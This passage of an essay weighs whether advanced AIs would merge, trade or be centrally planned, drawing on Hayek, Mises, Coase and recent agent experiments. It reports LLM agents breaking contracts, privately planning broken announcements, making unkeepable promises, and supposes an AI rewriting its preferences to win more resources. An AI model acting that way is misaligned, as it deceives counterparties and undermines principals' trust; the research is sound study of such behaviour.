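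*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) develops a version of this theory for programs with limited computing power, with proofs that a computer can check. It notes that the classical theory assumes each program has its opponent's exact code. Real rivals, however, might show each other one program and run another. Dai's plan has an advantage here because both sides watch the new AI being built.

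AI models can already read simple strategies fairly well. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88 percent of the time after the researchers removed the comments and telltale names. Newer models would probably do better, but these were short programs, and reading the goals of a large neural network is much harder. Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligences could read each other well enough to make binding deals, while humans could not take part because they could not read the superintelligences at all.

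Human control is another obstacle to merging. As Dai pointed out, an AI that lets humans correct it may be unable to merge with one that doesn't. The parties could design a joint AI that changes only if both sides consent, but then the humans could no longer correct it on their own. If the AIs don't merge, the correctable one could keep trading. Its disadvantage would then be at most the extra gain from merging instead of trading, which might be small if AI makes contracts easy to write and enforce.

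### Whether merging would arrive gradually

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that the ability to coordinate improves by degrees. Today's AIs cannot merge their goals, and he expects partial merging to come before perfect unity. He expects power to become concentrated gradually enough for people to notice the harm and respond. He also expects humans to hand over control to AIs when the AIs are only modestly better at coordinating than people are. Perfectly unified AIs would then become a problem later, and smarter successors could deal with it.

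His critics answer that a gradual process can end in a single agent. They also doubt that the problem can still be solved after humans give up control. If it can't, the only safe choice is to delay handing it over. And a change that is gradual for AIs may be sudden for people, since AIs could do many years' worth of thinking in one calendar year.

Some critics point out that developers already merge AI models by combining their weights. Barnett replies that this does not combine the values of two agents. He is right that it is a different process, since it involves no bargaining over the result and no transfer of property.

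Gradual progress in ability could also produce a sudden change in behavior. Suppose the cost of verifying a joint AI starts at $1.6 billion and halves every year. Two AIs that would gain $200 million from merging have no reason to do so until three years have passed. Barnett's prediction would still hold if different pairs of AIs reached this point at different times, but not if a single discovery made verification cheap for all of them at once. So his argument is a good reason to expect warning signs, such as joint ventures and enforceable contracts between AIs, but a weaker reason to expect much time between those signs and the first large mergers.

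### Whether AI agents keep their agreements now

Researchers have begun to test the simplest of these partial forms, in which agents make a contract and then have to keep it. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated catering contracts with each other and reached a deal in 159 of 162 negotiations.

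The models were much worse at keeping contracts. Each model played under a ready-made contract with a partner program that kept its side as long as the model did. The models broke the contract in 16 to 90 percent of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate, 90 percent, when it played the customer. It typically withheld the last payment once all the food had arrived. Making the contracts easier to keep did not reduce the rate.

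These models followed instructions to maximize their own gain. When the researchers told them not to break the contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, the rate of cheating fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent, and the models earned less. This suggests that an agent's honesty depends heavily on what its principal asks for, and principals may not ask for honesty if cheating is more profitable.

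Whether an AI keeps its word also depends on the situation. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents planned in private, announced a move and then acted. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break its word almost every time in another. In the games with the most deception, the models had already planned over 90 percent of these breaches in private. Some models treated announcements as binding and others did not, so the more trusting ones lost out from the first round. An earlier experiment, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), found that nine models departed from their public announcements in 56.6 percent of cases. This is weaker evidence of dishonesty, because the researchers had chosen the announcements for the models.

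Other failures have less to do with greed. *Empty Commitments* (2026) describes agents that promise to do things they have no means of doing. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) reports that in group chats, larger models and models that reason before answering drop a promise when anyone tells them to, even if they made the promise to someone else.

Enforcement helps AIs cooperate, but its form matters. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in a board game in which players often need each other's chips to reach their goals. Without contracts, the players broke 32 percent of their promises to pay for each other's moves, ranging from 1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for a small Qwen model. Contracts written in computer code, which the game carried out automatically, raised the players' combined score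 from 77 to 89 percent of the maximum.

Contracts written in ordinary language and judged by another AI sometimes led to worse results than no contract. On boards where each player needed the other, both players reached their goals in 79 percent of games with coded contracts, 61 percent with no contract and 46 percent with ordinary-language contracts. The players seemed to treat the ordinary-language contract as all they needed, so they made too few further trades.

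The experiment closest to a merger is in *CoopEval* (2026), by Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues. In single rounds of games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, recent models consistently defected. The researchers then offered them a mediator, a third party that would choose a move for any player who asked it to. The players knew its whole plan in advance, including how its choice would depend on who else had delegated. Delegating to it is like merging for a single decision. Mediators and enforced contracts produced the most cooperation, while repeated play was much less effective when partners kept changing. The players could take the mediator's honesty for granted because the researchers supplied it, but two rival superintelligences would have to build their own mediator.

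## Whether a unified system would still need prices

A merged AI that owned everything would have nobody to buy from or sell to, but it would still have to divide its computing power, energy and materials among competing projects. Whether it would need prices for this depends on the meaning of "price". In a market, a price is what one owner pays another. A shadow price is the value to a planner of one more unit of a scarce resource, which the planner can compute without exchange.

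### One split, with and without a market

Suppose a planner has 100 units of computing power to divide between scheduling ships and designing drugs. Scheduling is worth 20√*x* if it gets *x* units, and drug design is worth 10√*y* if it gets *y* units. Both have diminishing returns. The first unit given to scheduling adds 20, but the hundredth would add only about 1.

The planner should move units from one use to the other until one more would be worth the same in both. An extra unit adds about 10/√*x* to scheduling and 5/√*y* to drug design, and these amounts are equal when *x* is four times *y*. The best split is therefore 80 and 20, with a total value of about 224, compared with 212 for an even split. At the best split, one more unit would add about 1.12 in either use, which is the shadow price of computing power. The planner should build more computers if they cost less than 1.12 per unit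 of computing power, and reject any small new project that would produce less than that per unit.

Now suppose the two projects have separate owners, who each start with 50 units and measure value in dollars. At a price of $1.12, the shipping owner wants 80 units and the drug owner wants 20. The drug owner therefore sells 30 units for about $33.50. The split and the price are the same as the planner's, but here money changes hands. The trade leaves the shipping owner about $4 better off and the drug owner about $7.50 better off.

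The results can differ if one owner is poor. If the drug owner starts with all 100 units, and the shipping owner has only $50 and cannot borrow, the price falls to about $0.81 and the shipping owner can buy only 62 units. Market prices depend on what people can pay, whereas a planner's shadow prices depend on the planner's goals.

The two welfare theorems behind Goldstein and Salib's case for markets generalize this example. Under the first, competitive markets are Pareto efficient if everyone prefers more to less, nobody can influence prices on their own, and there is a market for everything that affects anyone, including pollution. The 62-unit outcome is Pareto efficient because the shipping owner has nothing left to offer for more units.

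A government that preferred the 80–20 split could move another $40 from the drug owner to the shipping owner and leave the rest to the market. Under the second theorem, a market can reach any efficient allocation given the right redistribution. The theorem also requires convexity, which roughly means that people like mixtures of goods and that production has no economies of scale.

Large AI training runs could violate convexity. Say two companies each need 60 of the 100 units for a training run worth $90 if finished and nothing otherwise. Below $1.50 a unit, they want 120 units between them, which is too many. Above $1.50, neither wants any. At $1.50 they might buy 0, 60 or 120 units, but never 100, so no price balances supply and demand. A planner would carry out one of the runs. But the planner's shadow price would be misleading, because one more unit is worth nothing while 20 more are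 worth $90. For projects this large, a unified system would have to compare whole plans.

When all the conditions hold, a perfect planner could beat a perfect market only by costing less to run. Goldstein and Salib accept that this is possible, but they expect AI to make markets very cheap to run as well.

### The socialist calculation debate

Ludwig von Mises argued in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920) that a government could not run an economy without markets for factories and materials, and economists have debated the claim since. Officials can see that 1,000 hectolitres of wine are better than 800. But a new railroad uses up labor, iron and coal to save other labor and materials, and officials need a common unit to tell whether it is worthwhile. If the state owns all the iron, nobody buys or sells it, so it has no price.

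Mises conceded that officials might be able to value a machine by working out what people would lose without it (its shadow price), but he thought they could not express this value in a common unit like money. A plan with a single goal answers this objection, because progress toward the goal is the unit. Such a plan can also count things that markets leave out. Mises admitted that the builders of a waterworks cannot put a price on the beauty of the waterfall it would spoil, but a planner that valued the waterfall could include it. Mises also argued that one person's mind is too weak to survey all the possible ways of producing things, but a superintelligence might not share this weakness.

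Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, replied in the 1930s that a socialist planning board could find prices by trial and error. It would announce a price, raise it if people wanted more than was available, and lower it if they wanted less. In the computing example, the two projects ask for 125 units at a price of 1, 80 at 1.25, and almost exactly 100 at 1.12. The method works even if the state owns both projects, so long as their managers answer honestly.

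In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange wrote that a computer could now solve the same equations in less than a second. He called the market a slow computing device of the pre-electronic age, whose errors cause business cycles. But he accepted that some economies might be too complex for any computer, and that planners would have to check their forecasts against what consumers bought. He also thought current prices were a poor guide to long-term investment, because a television industry, for example, creates the demand for televisions. He wanted planners to calculate future shadow prices instead.

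Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that the facts that go into the equations are scattered among millions of people, and that this is a bigger problem than solving the equations. A shipper knows about a half-empty vessel, and an estate agent knows about a newly available house. Official statistics lose such details because they lump together things that differ in place or quality. Prices let people act on facts they have never heard of. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers on other continents use less of it without knowing why the price rose.

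Hayek also considered a single mind that had all the facts about a small economy. He wrote that even this mind would not rethink its whole plan after every small change. It would give each resource a number that reflected its importance to the plan, and adjust quantities by comparing these "rates of equivalence", which are shadow prices. So Hayek thought such a planner would still need prices in this sense, but he did not claim that it would need trade.

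Hayek added in a 1968 lecture, *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek 2002), that competition uncovers facts that would otherwise remain unknown, including which goods are worth making at all. He said competition would be very wasteful if everyone already knew these facts. He also distinguished a market order, which serves many people's separate aims, from an economy in the strict sense, which serves a single ranking of aims. A superintelligence that pursued one goal with everything it owned would be an economy in this sense.

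Hayek admitted that nobody can directly test how well competition discovers facts, because this would require a list of the facts it should have found. One can only compare societies that rely on competition with societies that don't. The Soviet Union's stagnation is good evidence against human planners who had poor data and weak computers, but much weaker evidence about a superintelligent planner.

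### How much a superintelligence could overcome

The debate contains three separate objections to planning, and a superintelligence would not remove all of them equally.

| Objection | Would a superintelligence remove it? |
|---|---|
| **The calculation is too large** | Probably, for an economy like today's |
| **The knowledge is dispersed** | Largely, where it can record the knowledge and owners cannot keep it secret |
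| **Some knowledge arises only when people choose at prices** | Not for human wants, unless it can predict people's choices extremely well |

The size of the calculation is the easiest obstacle to overcome. If a plan for a million products could be reduced to a million linear equations, a standard method would solve them in fewer than 10^18 steps, which the fastest supercomputers can do in about a second. The same method would take a decade or more for a billion products, but much faster methods exist when each product needs only a few inputs. Real plans are harder to calculate because they involve uncertainty and projects that must be done completely or not at all.

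The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025) describes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's broader argument that AI planning will fail because some predictions, such as the result of a coin toss, depend on too many variables. But markets can't predict coin tosses either, and a planner only has to do as well as a market. Sunstein's other example, systems whose parts influence each other, is a more serious problem for planning. An economy of superintelligent AIs would be such a system, and its members might change their behavior as fast as the planner could model it.

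A unified system would face less of this problem, because its parts would not be trying to outwit it. It could also share out the work by having a central process send each part the current shadow price of computing power, and having each part reply with the amount it would use at that price. This is Lange's procedure inside a single system. Parts that all had the same goal would have no reason to exaggerate their needs.

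### When knowledge can move to the center

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) examine dispersed knowledge in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, a chapter written for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume on transformative AI. They model who should own a business when some of the knowledge it needs is local.

One of their examples is a chain of cafés. Each manager can work hard to learn what the neighborhood likes, but no contract can specify this effort in advance. If the manager owns the café and its ovens, she can still use what she has learned after a dispute with headquarters. This strengthens her bargaining position and gives her more reason to learn. If headquarters owns the café, a dispute leaves her with nothing. But headquarters can't make good use of the café without her knowledge, so it gains nothing from owning it. The managers should therefore own the cafés. This restates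 Hayek's conclusion in terms of property rights.

This changes if AI can extract the manager's knowledge from sales records, video and conversations. Only the shopkeeper used to know that a customer loved peppermint ice cream, but now a retailer's head office can learn it from the data. Headquarters can then own both the knowledge and the ovens, and coordinate all the cafés.

Let λ be the number of times more valuable a manager's extra effort is when headquarters runs the cafés together, and let α be the share of that effort's ordinary value she could get on her own. With two cafés, central ownership is better whenever

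λ > 1 + 3α.

If α is 0.2, coordination has to make her effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. Central ownership may also be better below this threshold if the extra effort it draws from headquarters is valuable enough.

With *N* similar cafés, and a headquarters that can process information about only *K* of them, the condition becomes

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

For 100 cafés and the same α, the threshold is about 2.4 if headquarters can handle half the cafés and about 1.2 if it can handle them all. AI therefore favors central control both by making knowledge easier to transfer and by letting headquarters process more of it.

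Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite Mrs. Fields Cookies, where a computer system in the 1980s told each store when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Their other example is Walmart, which linked its stores by satellite from 1987 and came to have central managers decide what each one would stock. These cases show that computers can replace a good deal of local judgment. But both companies bought supplies at market prices and sold to customers who could shop elsewhere. Mises had made the same point about state enterprises, which could calculate because a market economy surrounded them. Walmart's success is therefore weak evidence that a planner could manage after it had absorbed every supplier and competitor.

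Some decisions would stay local even if AIs made all of them. Radio signals take minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to act on its own. This is a reason to delegate but not to trade, since the rover and its controllers belong to the same agency. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that contracts between AIs would still have gaps, so the AIs might need to control their own assets when something unexpected happened. But in their model, ownership matters because managers care about their own rewards. An AI that fully shared headquarters' goal would learn local customers' tastes without needing to own any assets. The case for centralization is therefore stronger for the loyal copies that Dai describes than for human managers.

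In a 2023 essay for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu called AI planning only a superficial answer to Hayek. Hayek wrote that local knowledge cannot enter into statistics, and Acemoglu concluded from this that even an all-powerful language model could not deal with such knowledge. This doesn't follow, because a system that tracked every machine and parcel separately would not have to aggregate them as statistics do.

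Acemoglu's argument about power is better. He writes that Stalin had enough information during the Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s, which killed five million people, and used it to take as much grain as he could. Greater intelligence would not have made Stalin's plan less cruel. The same objection applies to any planner that nobody can remove, however it calculates. Acemoglu also warns that markets may stop making use of dispersed knowledge if most people get their information from the same AI model. He thinks governments may have to regulate AI to keep decisions decentralized, although people have usually cited Hayek to oppose regulation.

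### Knowledge that comes from choosing

Goldstein and Salib distinguish aggregating information from eliciting it. Computers can help aggregate facts that people have reported, but people often can't say what they want until they see actual products at actual prices. In a stronger view, which they take from Hayek's 1968 lecture, the information may not even exist until then. A commuter may not know whether a quieter train is worth $3 to her until she has to pay $3 for it.

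Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* gives the example of Sony's Walkman. Sony's market research found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, but co-founder Akio Morita launched one anyway in 1979, and it changed how people listened to music. The essay concludes that more or better surveys could not have led Sony to the Walkman, since people came to want one partly because it was there to buy.

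The example supports the case for experiments more clearly than the case for private ownership. Morita overruled his own company's research, as a central planner could overrule a forecast, and the product was tested when people chose whether to buy it. A planner could run the same test by giving everyone an income and selling products from state factories, as Lange proposed. The planner could not simply hand out the products, because people who give up nothing for a product reveal little about how much they want it.

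An unpopular idea has more chances of getting support when resources have separate owners. If ten companies each have an independent 10 percent chance of backing it, the chance that at least one does is 65 percent. A planner that relied on a single judgment would have a 10 percent chance of backing it. The planner could do better by setting aside resources for projects it expected to fail, but it would have to keep doing so after most of them did fail.

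Cosmos Institute also retells a story by the economist Israel Kirzner, in which a mother pays five dollars for a toy that soothes her child. The toy is marbles in a plastic container, which she could have put together at home for less than a dollar if she had thought of it. Kirzner's point is that entrepreneurs notice opportunities that others miss, even when everyone has the same facts. This is a weak argument against a superintelligent planner, which should notice far more such opportunities than people do. The Walkman is a harder case for the planner because the missing fact was how people would feel about something they had never tried.

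### A welfare theorem for changeable minds

The second welfare theorem assumes that each participant has one stable set of preferences and that the list of participants is fixed. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) drops both assumptions. An advanced AI might prefer computing power to electricity when it works as an accountant and the reverse when it runs a laboratory. It might also rewrite its preferences, copy itself or change what others want.

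The standard proof finds prices at which nobody can afford anything they would prefer to what the intended allocation gives them. If an AI's preferences depend on the context, prices that work in one context may fail in another. Perrier lists seven conditions that the proof would then need. One is convexity. Society would also have to settle whose welfare counts, which of an AI's preferences to use, and how to treat copies and self-modification. The law would have to directly protect any rights that money cannot replace. It would have to be impossible for anyone to manipulate others' preferences before trading begins, and officials would have to be able to verify the result.

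In the computing example, a government gives the shipping owner an extra $40 so that it can buy 80 units. Before the market opens, a rival could manipulate the owner into spending the money on electricity instead. The market would still work, but it would no longer produce the allocation the government intended.

Perrier's result is about the standard proof, so prices might still work in some other way. The verification condition is also close to true by definition, because the theorem concerns allocations that officials can certify. Advertising changes human preferences too, so not all of these problems are new. The problem of lumpy individual choices, like the training runs, may even shrink in a large economy, since Perrier proves that such choices average out in a population so large that no single member matters.

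None of this supports planning. A planner that wanted to give an AI what it prefers would also have to decide which preferences count and whether ten copies of the same AI deserve ten shares.

### If the consumers are AIs

Much of the case for consumer prices is that nobody can read a person's wants directly. A system with one goal and no one else to serve has no wants to discover. It would still need to learn facts about the world, such as whether a new chip design works, but it could learn them from experiments. Shadow prices would be enough for the rest of its planning.

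A planner that served many AIs with different goals might be able to read their preferences from their code, though no one can do this reliably for today's models. If it became possible, an AI would not have to buy something to show how much it wanted it. The planner could even learn preferences that form only through choice, by running a copy of the AI, offering it a new product at several prices and observing what it chose. Each test would use computing power, so with billions of AIs it might take less computing power to let them choose for themselves.

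Even if the planner reads each AI's satisfaction accurately, an AI could change its own satisfaction to get more resources. Suppose the drug project is an AI whose satisfaction from computing power is 10√*y*, and the planner maximizes total satisfaction. If the AI rewrites itself so that its satisfaction becomes 20√*y*, the planner gives it 50 units instead of 20, and the AI pays nothing. In a market, the extra 30 units would cost it at least $33.50, however strongly it wanted them.

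The planner could ban such changes, but it would then have to distinguish them from ordinary learning. It could also give each AI a fixed budget of points to divide among everything it wants, so an AI that asked for more computing power would get less electricity. The points would then work very much like money, even though a single system owned everything they could buy.

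## Larger organizations or more trade: theory and experiments with AI agents

A system that gives its parts budgets of points is using a market technique inside one organization. Separate owners face a related choice with every task, between doing it themselves and paying someone else to do it. AI can reduce the cost of both, so Coase's theory alone doesn't predict whether firms will grow or shrink.

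The table shows three ways AI could change the first section's example, in which a firm grows until its internal cost reaches the market's.

| | Cost of using the market | Cost of the first transaction inside | Rise with each further transaction | Firm stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before AI** | $10 | $4 | 1 cent | 600 transactions |
| **AI halves every cost** | $5 | $2 | 0.5 cents | 600 transactions |
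| **AI helps trade more** | $3 | $2 | 0.5 cents | 200 transactions |
| **AI helps management more** | $5 | $0.80 | 0.2 cents | 2,100 transactions |

If AI halves every cost, the firm stays the same size. Forecasting firm size therefore requires knowing which cost will fall faster.

Size here means the number of transactions, not the number of employees. The blogger arcove points out in *Cores and Seams* that a large firm might eventually have one employee or none. Employment statistics could therefore show firms shrinking while they took over more of the economy.

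### The forecast of more trade

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) focus on the cost of using markets. They consider AI agents that search, negotiate and buy for people and companies, rather than superintelligence. Like Krier, they expect such agents to make deals much cheaper to arrange and enforce. An agent could collect dozens of quotes at once, or start negotiating for a summer rental in January of the year before.

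Shahidi and his co-authors expect "significant shifts" in what firms make themselves and what they buy. Most of the savings they describe come from cheaper dealings with outsiders, so their argument favors more trade.

They also think AI will make some better market designs practical. One is deferred acceptance, a procedure for matching workers with jobs. Workers apply to their first choice, employers provisionally keep the applicants they like best, and rejected workers apply to their next choice until nobody wants to apply again. The result is stable, meaning no worker and employer would both prefer each other to their own matches. But both sides have to rank their options, and few people could rank thousands of jobs. An AI agent could work out a ranking from conversations with its user and from the user's past choices. The exchange would be voluntary, although a central computer would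 arrange the matches and could do so without prices.

Cheaper search can also make a market more expensive to use. Suppose 200 people want jobs at 20 companies, and each sends five applications, so an average company gets 50. If reading an application costs $2, the company spends $100. Once AI agents write applications for free, everyone applies to every company, and each company spends $400 reading 200 applications, from which it learns less about who wants the job. It may then prefer to promote an existing employee. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond with fees, limits and identity checks. They also warn that sellers may make their prices harder to compare. Price differences between sellers persisted on the internet, though many economists had expected it to eliminate them. Shahidi and colleagues leave the overall effect on welfare as an empirical question.

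*The Headless Firm* (2026) makes a more definite forecast. It predicts that in fields where knowledge changes quickly, large integrated companies will lose ground to highly specialized agents coordinated by only a thin layer of software. Its authors founded a company that builds infrastructure for this kind of business, so they have a commercial interest in the forecast.

### The forecast of larger firms

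Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, give several reasons to expect the opposite. They observe that obstacles to unlimited growth seem to come from human limitations that AI does not share. People communicate slowly and know more than they can put into words, while AI agents can exchange information almost instantly. Like Dai, they expect firms to save on supervision if developers can design AI agents that never shirk.

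A third reason is that AI agents produce training data as they work. A firm can use this data to improve its agents and copy the improvement to all of them, so the firm that does the most work learns the fastest. For example, suppose that costs fall by 20 percent each time a firm's total past output doubles, a figure that is not from the chapter. A firm with ten times the past output of each rival would then have about 48 percent of their costs. If the rivals merged, they could pool their experience and close most of the gap.

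AI may also carry skills from one industry to another, which would allow firms to expand into new markets. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which firms can merge to combine their capabilities or split to divide them. As AI gradually reduces the cost of running an organization, the model's economy shifts suddenly from many specialized firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries. The gradual fall in costs would give regulators little warning of such a shift.

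The argument about faster communication is weaker than it looks, because agents at different firms could also communicate at the speed of computers. Speed favors large firms only where agents would tell colleagues something they would hide from outsiders. The argument about data is stronger, because a firm helps its competitors by selling its data but not by using it internally.

Hadfield and Koh also give reasons to doubt that supervision will become unnecessary. Developers cannot fully specify what they want an AI agent to do, much as no employment contract covers every situation, and they cannot be sure what goal the agent has learned. Copies of one agent may also make the same mistake at the same time. A firm with a million copies would have to guard against this, as would firms in a market where they all used the same model.

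Pricing software could lead firms to do more in-house. Hadfield and Koh describe experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and they cite similar evidence from German gas stations. A company whose suppliers all charged inflated prices would have a reason to make its own parts, as in Dai's example of the engine maker and the boat builder.

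The two forecasts may both be right, in different industries. The blogger arcove expects very large firms and many tiny ones to exist at the same time, as happened with the internet. Firms would buy work from outsiders when they can easily check the result, and keep it in-house when checking is hard and trust matters. For example, a firm could more easily buy testable code from a stranger than a secret research program. This is only a guess, but it follows from Coase's reasoning, since the difficulty of checking a supplier's work is one of the costs of using a market.

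### An auction among agents with one owner

Researchers have recently begun to test how AI agents divide up work under market bidding and under central direction. In most of these experiments, one experimenter controls every agent and wants one result. The experiments can therefore test how well bidding works inside a single system, but not whether separate owners would persist. A company that found auctions efficient could run them among its own agents and still buy up all its competitors.

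*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes the Harvard system mentioned in the first section. The system's populations had 10 to 17 agents, according to the Kempner Institute. The agents in each population ran on the same language model and differed only in their instructions. At each step of a problem, every agent whose instructions fit the situation enters an auction, and the highest bidder acts. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and the last agent to act collects the reward if the answer is correct.

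Suppose a planner bids 2, a worker bids 3 and a checker bids 5, and a correct answer earns 10. The planner pays 2 to the system and receives 3 from the worker, for a profit of 1. The worker pays 3 and receives 5, for a profit of 2. The checker pays 5 and receives 10. Part of the reward therefore reaches agents that helped early, although nobody has judged their contributions. If the answer is wrong, the checker loses 5. The system removes agents that run out of money and replaces many of them with corrected versions. It also makes slightly altered copies of the richest agents.

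The system sets each new agent's bid just above the highest competing bid, which guarantees that the agent wins once, and never changes it afterward. Agents that bid more than their work is worth go bankrupt, so the surviving bids come to approximate the value of the work. The researchers also tried letting the language model choose the bids, but the fixed rule worked best.

On mathematics problems, the accuracy of market agents built on Llama-3.1-8B rose from 15.9 percent before training to 57 percent in the best run. The mean was 43.9 percent, below the 51.9 percent officially reported for a single agent using the same model. The comparison was unequal because each agent in the market could write only a few sentences at a time and the two systems had different computing budgets. The team plans to compare the approaches with equal budgets.

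The researchers removed the auction in a test on financial research, where each agent could use only one of four tools. Mean accuracy fell from 52.5 to 48 percent, a difference of less than one question on the 20-question test. Accuracy fell much further, to 33.5 percent, when the system stopped copying rich agents, and to 26 percent when it stopped correcting failed ones. Replacing and copying agents therefore seem to have mattered more than bidding. A manager could do both without a market, although here the system used the agents' market earnings to decide which to copy or replace.

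The researchers did not compare their market with any system in which a manager assigned the work. Their results are therefore evidence that a market can organize weak agents, but not that it does so better than a manager would.

In another financial test, the researchers added a generalist agent that could use all four tools. It multiplied briefly and then shrank back to a single copy, while two kinds of specialist grew to between five and eight agents each. Specialists can evidently survive alongside a generalist, but this generalist ran on the same model as the specialists and differed only in its tools and instructions, so it was a poor stand-in for a superintelligence that is better at everything.

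### Whether agents can judge what to bid

In ordinary markets, sellers choose their own prices, so they need some idea of what a job will cost and whether they can do it. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan 2026) uses a simple model to show why this knowledge is valuable. To illustrate with figures that are not from the paper, suppose a finished task is worth $10. A cheap agent costs $1 to run and can do half of all tasks, and an expensive one costs $3 and can do 80 percent. Whether one can do a task is independent of whether the other can.

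Always using the cheap agent yields $4 a task on average. Always using the expensive one yields $5, and so does running both. If each agent knows in advance which tasks it can do, the average rises to $7.30, because the cheapest capable agent gets each task and nobody pays for an attempt that will fail. A manager with the same knowledge could do equally well, so a market has an advantage only if the agents know something about their abilities that the manager doesn't.

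To find out whether they do, Fradkin and Krishnan gave six AI models 93 real software problems. Before each attempt, the model had to estimate its chance of success and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it would process. Three of the models solved the same share of the problems but made very different forecasts.

| | Problems solved | Average forecast of success | Tokens forecast | Tokens used | Auctions won |
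|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Pro Preview** | 80.6% | 92.9% | 1,801 | 55,969 | 84.6% |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 80.6% | 76.5% | 14,774 | 35,820 | 28.2% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 80.6% | 63.2% | 2,909 | 25,036 | 5.4% |

The last column comes from simulated auctions in which each model bid alone against a random maximum price between $0 and $1. The researchers calculated each bid from the model's own forecasts, as the payment at which it would expect to break even if every failure cost it $2. Ignoring computing costs, a model with success probability *p* should bid

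2(1 − *p*)/*p* dollars.

An accurate forecast of 80.6 percent gives a bid of 48 cents. Gemini's average forecast gives a bid of 15 cents, so it won most auctions. GPT-5.2's average forecast gives a bid of $1.16, above the highest possible price, so it won only when it was unusually confident. The two models therefore got very different amounts of work, although they were equally capable. Gemini's overconfidence also helped it earn the largest profit of the six models.

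Fradkin and Krishnan then gave each model a short summary of its past record, including how overconfident it had been. The forecasts improved, but the average profit did not. *Agent, Know Thyself! (and bid accordingly)* explains that a model's forecasts can be right on average and still be useless for assigning work. If two models each solve eight problems in ten and forecast 80 percent every time, their forecasts match their success rates exactly but don't show which model should take the next problem.

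All six models are well behind today's best, and developers could train newer ones to predict their own success. If that worked, it might also help managers, who could ask each agent for its forecast.

### Managers, markets and single agents

Fradkin and Krishnan also ran a live version in which the six models bid for 50 of the software problems. If the winner failed, another model could try. This system solved 29 problems, compared with 24 when GPT-5.2 made every attempt. The difference could easily be due to chance. It may also have come from using several models rather than from the bidding.

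To separate these two explanations, they kept the six models but had another model, GPT-5.2-pro, assign the work. The models solved 27 problems with this central router and 23 in a new run of the market. But two runs of the same market design had differed by six problems, so a gap of four does not show that central direction is better. The tools made a larger difference. With better tools and twice the time, GPT-5.2 alone solved 35 problems, although it used at least 55 times as much computing.

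Fradkin and Krishnan acknowledge that this was "not a real market". One operator paid all the costs and used the bids in a formula for assigning work. They expect the best system to combine bids with central records of how reliable each bidder has been.

Krishnan used a different kind of manager and got a result more favorable to markets. In Strange Loop Canon's *Why Coase needs Hayek*, he describes giving three systems 15 tasks in coding, reasoning and synthesis. The managing model split each task into parts, sent them to three workers, criticized the answers and revised the result.

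| | Average score out of 10 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Three models bidding for each task** | 7.2 | $1.34 |
| **One strong model alone** | 7.2 | $1.69 |
| **A managing model with three workers** | 6.7 | $5.33 |

The market's advantage came mainly from reasoning tasks, where it scored 7.1 and the others just over 5. Much of that lead was due to a single probability problem that only the market got right. In coding, the single model won or tied three of the five tasks, probably because it could keep the whole program in view. Krishnan thinks the market did well on reasoning because a different model could try again after a failure. A manager could order a second attempt too, so the market's advantage may be due more to retries than to prices. Krishnan also accepts that 15 tasks are thin evidence.

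The two experiments tested different kinds of central direction. The router only chose who would do a task, while Krishnan's manager also had to divide the task and combine the results. A manager who assigns tasks well can still be bad at dividing them and combining the results. Coase's overstretched managers had the same difficulty, and Patel's automated firm would have to solve it on a huge scale.

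The largest comparison is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025). They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, with a single agent and four kinds of team. The teams and the single agent had similar computing budgets. In one kind of team, a central agent assigned and checked the work. In another, the agents debated as equals until they agreed. The table compares the results of these two kinds of team with those of a single agent.

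| Task | Central direction | Debate among equals |
|---|---|---|
| **Financial analysis** | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| **Finding information on the web** | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| **Common office tasks** | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| **Making objects in the game Minecraft** | −50.3% | −41.5% |

Central direction was best for financial analysis, where agents could study different documents at the same time and one agent could combine their findings. Debate did better on the other three tasks, although on Minecraft both kinds of team did much worse than a single agent. To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and finished in three turns, while a team divided the recipe, the inventory and the actual work among three members.

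Central checking also limited the spread of mistakes. By one measure based on records of the agents' work, teams whose members worked separately multiplied errors 17.2 times, while centrally directed teams multiplied them 4.4 times. The difference was much smaller when measured by failed tasks, with all teams, including those without checks, failing about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

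These results favor central direction over debate for some tasks, but the experiments didn't test markets, because the debating agents had no prices, payments or property. The experiments also used older models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kim and colleagues found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could do more than about 45 percent of the tasks. Today's best models pass that level on many more tasks, so some work that once needed a manager or a market may now need only one agent.

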